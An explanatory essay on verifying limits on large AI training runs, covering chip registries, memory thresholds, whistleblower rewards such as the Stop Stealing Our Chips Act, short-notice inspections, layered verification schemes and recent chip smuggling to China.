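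Engineers worry more about tampering, because a chip's owner has physical access to it and plenty of time. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with such access might extract the secret key that identifies a chip. They propose identifying each GPU by small differences in its hardware instead, a method that was up to 100 percent accurate in small tests.

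Ansari argues that imperfect protection can be enough. Against companies and criminals, it only has to make cheating cost more than compliance. A government's laboratory could probably defeat the protection on a single chip, but doing so on thousands would be implausibly expensive, and inspectors might find traces of the tampering. Scale-out helps the overseer here, because cheating on a 290,000-chip run would require tampering with every chip. A flaw that works on every chip through software, or one that someone introduces during manufacturing, would remove that advantage.

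Chips already sold can never gain a license check or a guarantee processor that isn't in their hardware, though an update might add location software to some of them. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, chips sold before a new function arrives would make up about 40 percent of all the computing power ever sold one year later, 16 percent after two years and 3 percent after four. But the old chips would still be usable, and the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents in use at the start of 2026 are enough for about 50 simultaneous 100-day runs of 10²⁷ FLOP. Better algorithms will let each of those runs produce more capable models.

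## Registries, whistleblowers and inspections

Even when chips are too old to have built-in controls, an overseer can trace them through their owners and the people who pay for, install and maintain them. This works whether the chips are on one campus or spread across a hundred small sites.

In May 2026, Robi Rahman of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute examined how much oversight may come to depend on registries, whistleblowers and inspections. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* concludes from simulations that determined developers could exceed existing training thresholds with hardware kept below proposed registration levels, at a cost that rises steeply with the size of the run. The simulations go far beyond anything developers have tested. Their formulas come from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, and some simulated runs use up to 250 times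 as many.

Spreading a run over many sites also makes it harder to keep secret in some ways. By the estimate used earlier, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs about 580,000 H100s across 40 sites, compared with 290,000 at one site, to finish in the same time. The developer also has to find 40 sites and hire people to equip and maintain them.

### A record for every chip

A chip registry would give each advanced chip a unique number at the factory. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a central database that records the chip's owners, its declared use and every transfer between organizations or across borders. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* proposes continuing the record until the chip is destroyed, much as inspectors account for nuclear material. Inspectors would need the record of destruction to tell scrapped chips from missing ones.

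According to the study, a registry is feasible in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen factories made chips with features below 14 nanometers in 2023. Sastry and colleagues think it would be very hard to secretly build a factory that could make untraced "ghost chips" anywhere near the state of the art. A known factory could still leave chips off the registry, so *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes random visits to check what the production lines are making.

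Chips often change hands several times before anyone switches them on. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes making the last recorded holder of a diverted chip responsible for it, which would give each company a reason to check its buyers. According to the paper, random audits should be enough to catch diversion, because a frontier training run takes so many chips.

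The arithmetic supports this for large runs. Suppose 290,000 of the world's 15 million H100-equivalents, or about 1.9 percent, had disappeared from a complete register. Auditors who tried to locate 155 chips chosen at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If only 1,000 had disappeared, they would have to check about 45,000 for the same chance. But 1,000 H100s can reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month. Random checks alone therefore won't enforce a limit that low, though auditors could do better by concentrating on suspicious owners.

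One missing chip also proves little, since it may have been stolen or recorded incorrectly. Auditors would need to find a pattern, such as several missing chips traced to the same reseller.

### Counting memory as well as speed

The draft treaty's registration limit of 16 H100s is based only on speed. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a cluster of them can stay within the limit and still hold a much larger model than 16 H100s could.

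Rahman would therefore add a second limit of 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s, and make owners register if they exceed either limit. In the simulations, an evader would then need about five times as many sites to produce an equally good model, and a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about 50 percent more. The extra sites may matter more than the extra cost, because each one is another place where somebody could notice the evasion.

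Rahman expects little inconvenience for ordinary users, since a standard server with eight H100s has only 640 gigabytes. But eight of Nvidia's newer B200s already exceed the treaty's speed limit, so a laboratory with one such server would have to register it under either rule.

### Staff and money

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) counted the people companies credited for their models. OpenAI listed 287 for GPT-4, Meta 529 for Llama 3 and Google 1,254 for Gemini. These lists probably leave out many others who could report a violation, such as the people who built the data centers.

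A secret run is more likely to be reported when more people are involved, just as a verifier is more likely to detect one by sampling more records. If each person independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting the run, the chance of at least one report would be 95 percent with 300 people but only 26 percent with 30. The 1 percent figure is invented, and people don't decide independently, because an employer can choose loyal staff or frighten all of them at once.

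Rahman expects a spread-out run to be especially exposed to whistleblowers because it needs more workers, and treats each of them as a potential reporter. This overstates the exposure, because a technician who installs servers in one building may not know that they belong to a larger run. The number of people who know about a violation could therefore grow much more slowly than the workforce. As a partial remedy, Baker and colleagues would let employees see, in confidence, some of what their employer has declared to the overseer, and meet the overseer's staff regularly in person. The technician could then at least notice that the building is missing from the employer's declaration.

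AI may also reduce the number of people involved in a violation, leaving fewer potential whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues suggest training AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A developer could remove that training, but whoever removed it would be another potential whistleblower.

A bill in Congress, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would pay for such reports through a reward program at the Commerce Department's export control bureau. Representatives Tom Kean and Julie Johnson introduced the House version in December 2025 (Rep. Tom Kean's office, *Kean, Johnson Introduce Bill to Protect American AI Chips*, 2025). The Senate passed its version on May 20, 2026 (U.S. Congress, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, 2026), by a unanimous vote (Sen. Mark Warner's office, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors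 into China*, 2026). The bill was pending in the House on June 11 (whistleblower.law, *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap*, 2026). If it is still pending when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

The House version would pay informants 10 to 30 percent of any fine above $1 million that the government collects, according to the online summary *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. Informants wouldn't have to be US citizens, and the bill would protect them from employer retaliation. But an informant would get nothing if the government couldn't collect, which could easily happen when the smuggler is a foreign shell company. The bill covers only illegal exports, so someone who reported a secret training run on legally purchased chips would earn no reward. Rahman wants a parallel program for such cases.

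Large purchases also leave financial records. At 2025 prices, the 580,000 H100s in the 40-site example would cost about $18 billion. A private company could hardly spend that much without its banks, investors and accountants asking what it was for. Rahman compares searching for such purchases to how banks look for money laundering. But a purchase of 1,000 H100s, for about $31 million, would look like ordinary business for a small cloud company. Baker and colleagues treat financial audits as a supplement to other checks because people can forge documents, though forgery is riskier when employees have a safe way to report it.

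### Inspections at short notice

Rahman models inspections on the New START treaty, which let American and Russian teams visit each other's nuclear sites. The paper says these visits took place 18 times a year from 2011 to 2022, but 18 was the yearly maximum for each side, and the visits stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. They still show that two rivals can let each other's inspectors into some of their most secret facilities.

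Agreeing on the number of inspections can be difficult. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the 1963 negotiations over a nuclear test ban, in which the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because instruments couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but each visit was also an opportunity to spy. The treaty the two countries signed that year left out underground tests. Daley considers both numbers political judgments about how much uncertainty a government could accept. Governments would face the same choice with data centers, which hold valuable models and customers' data.

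Researchers disagree about how well inspections work against a training run spread across many sites. Rahman thinks they are particularly effective, because evidence from one site could expose all the others. Baker and colleagues think spreading out a run makes inspections less effective, because inspectors need to know where to go and satellite images are less useful for finding small sites. They expect whistleblowing and chip records to be less affected. Both views can be right if inspectors act mainly on tips. A visit can confirm that an unmarked building contains AI chips, but random visits are very unlikely to find that building.

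Inspectors would also have to visit the suspected sites at about the same time. Newer training methods let a run continue after some of its sites drop out, so closing one site might only warn the operators of the others.

### How the measures combine

Baker and colleagues reviewed the literature and conducted 18 interviews with experts to look for ways to catch even a state determined to cheat. In their scheme, an overseer has to check that declared computing work is what its owner says it is, that it follows the rules, that known data centers run no other large jobs, and that nobody has a large hidden stock of chips. A cheater will target the weakest check, so excellent monitoring of declared data centers is of little use if nobody looks for undeclared ones.

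They propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four checks:

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign a record of their own work | Present chips are probably hackable |
| Network taps | Devices compare data moving between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
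| Power meters and other sensors | Overseers compare the chips' physical activity with the declared work | Measurements are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations in confidence | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Overseers question staff | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Governments use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

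The first three layers depend on technology that still needs a lot of work. Taps and sensors also can't monitor a machine that nobody knows about, so to find hidden chips these layers rely on custody records or on hardware that blocks unapproved jobs. The scheme therefore includes a registry, even though it isn't one of the six layers.

The other three could start soon, and they also protect the technical ones. For example, a state might try to secretly add a weakness to a chip's design. One of the experts, who had worked in chip manufacturing, said that many people at the manufacturer would normally know about such a change and several would have to sign off on it. Any of them could report it.

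If each of the three personnel layers had an even chance of exposing a hidden run, and the layers were independent, together they would expose it 88 percent of the time. Their independence seems doubtful when the cheater is a government, although Baker and colleagues call their layers "largely independent". A security service that can silence whistleblowers can also coach people for interviews and hunt for foreign spies, so the combined chance could be much closer to 50 percent than to 88.

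The scheme covers only the use of thousands of advanced chips for several months. Baker and colleagues concede that training on huge numbers of consumer devices would undermine the technical layers, which monitor AI chips. They expect the personnel layers to still work in that case, because so many people would have to take part.

### What smuggling shows

Smugglers are estimated to have brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, despite efforts by governments and manufacturers to keep track of them. If each chip was roughly as fast as an H100, they would make up about 3 percent of the world's stock at the start of 2026. That is more than the 290,000 needed for a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP at one site, though the smuggled chips presumably went to many different buyers.

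At the Senate hearing on December 3, Nvidia's Jensen Huang blamed a "very complicated" supply chain. Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which build them into machines and sell those to data centers and cloud providers, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). A custody register is meant for this situation because it would require the computer maker to record who received each machine.

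The hearing also covered an inspection of Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer in Singapore that US investigators suspect of diverting chips to China. Huang said Nvidia's staff became suspicious when Megaspeed wouldn't let them look inside some boxed servers. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, according to Mollman. Both companies deny wrongdoing.

In that case a refusal was enough to cause alarm, and Baker and colleagues point out that a treaty could treat refusal as a sign of a violation, as nuclear agreements do. But Nvidia, as a supplier, had no authority to open the boxes. It could stop future sales, which would not affect the machines Megaspeed already had. It also earned money from the customer it was inspecting, which is a good reason to have someone else do the inspections.

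A registry would do less about remote access to chips. In the opening statement printed in Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, named remote access as a way around export controls, along with smuggling and intermediaries in other countries. When a Chinese developer rents chips in Malaysia over the internet, every chip is where the registry says it is, so only checks on the customer would reveal the problem.

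The Senate's investigation is ongoing. According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), the committee has authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on December 17.

The smuggling is strong evidence against the controls of the past few years, but weaker evidence against a registry, which nobody has yet tried. The millions of chips already in use are a bigger problem. Baker and colleagues think officials could trace many of them and verify their owners after the fact. That should be fairly easy for a large cloud company's chips and much harder for chips that have passed through several resellers. *International Security Applications* proposes including older chips in the register and sending inspectors to randomly chosen owners to check that they still have them. Neither measure would find owners who never come forward.

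### Companies, private evaders and states

A law-abiding company with five campuses would enter five addresses in the register, so splitting a training run among them would make no difference to an overseer. The company would worry mainly about its secrets. Baker and colleagues consider a list of chips much less sensitive than records of what the chips are doing, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear bases were. Sastry and colleagues raise concerns about the privacy of smaller owners, and suggest tracking only certain chips or large quantities.

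For actors who want to hide, Rahman rates the recommended measures as follows. The ratings are judgments, not test results.

| Measure | Against a private evader | Against a state |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium |

A private group trying to evade oversight has to buy chips on a market that governments can regulate, pay for them through banks and hire people who can earn a reward for reporting it. Registries, whistleblower rewards and inspections would probably stop such a group from secretly matching the largest training runs of the day. They offer much less protection against a group with 1,000 chips, which will become more dangerous every year as algorithms improve.

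A state can fund training from a secret budget, turn inspectors away and imprison anyone who talks. It may also have its own chip factories. Huawei's expected output for 2026 would be enough for three 100-day training runs of 10²⁷ FLOP, each at a single site, and a registry without access to the factories would record none of those chips. A whistleblower reward program in Washington can't easily reach people inside a foreign government's project. Other countries would have to rely mostly on their intelligence services, as they often have with nuclear weapons. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has frequently learned of violations from national agencies.

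Governments would accept inspectors only if they wanted warning of their rivals' training runs. Daley thinks this is plausible while both sides expect any lead to be small and temporary. A government that believed it was about to gain a decisive lead would have good reason to refuse, and inspections could not change its mind.
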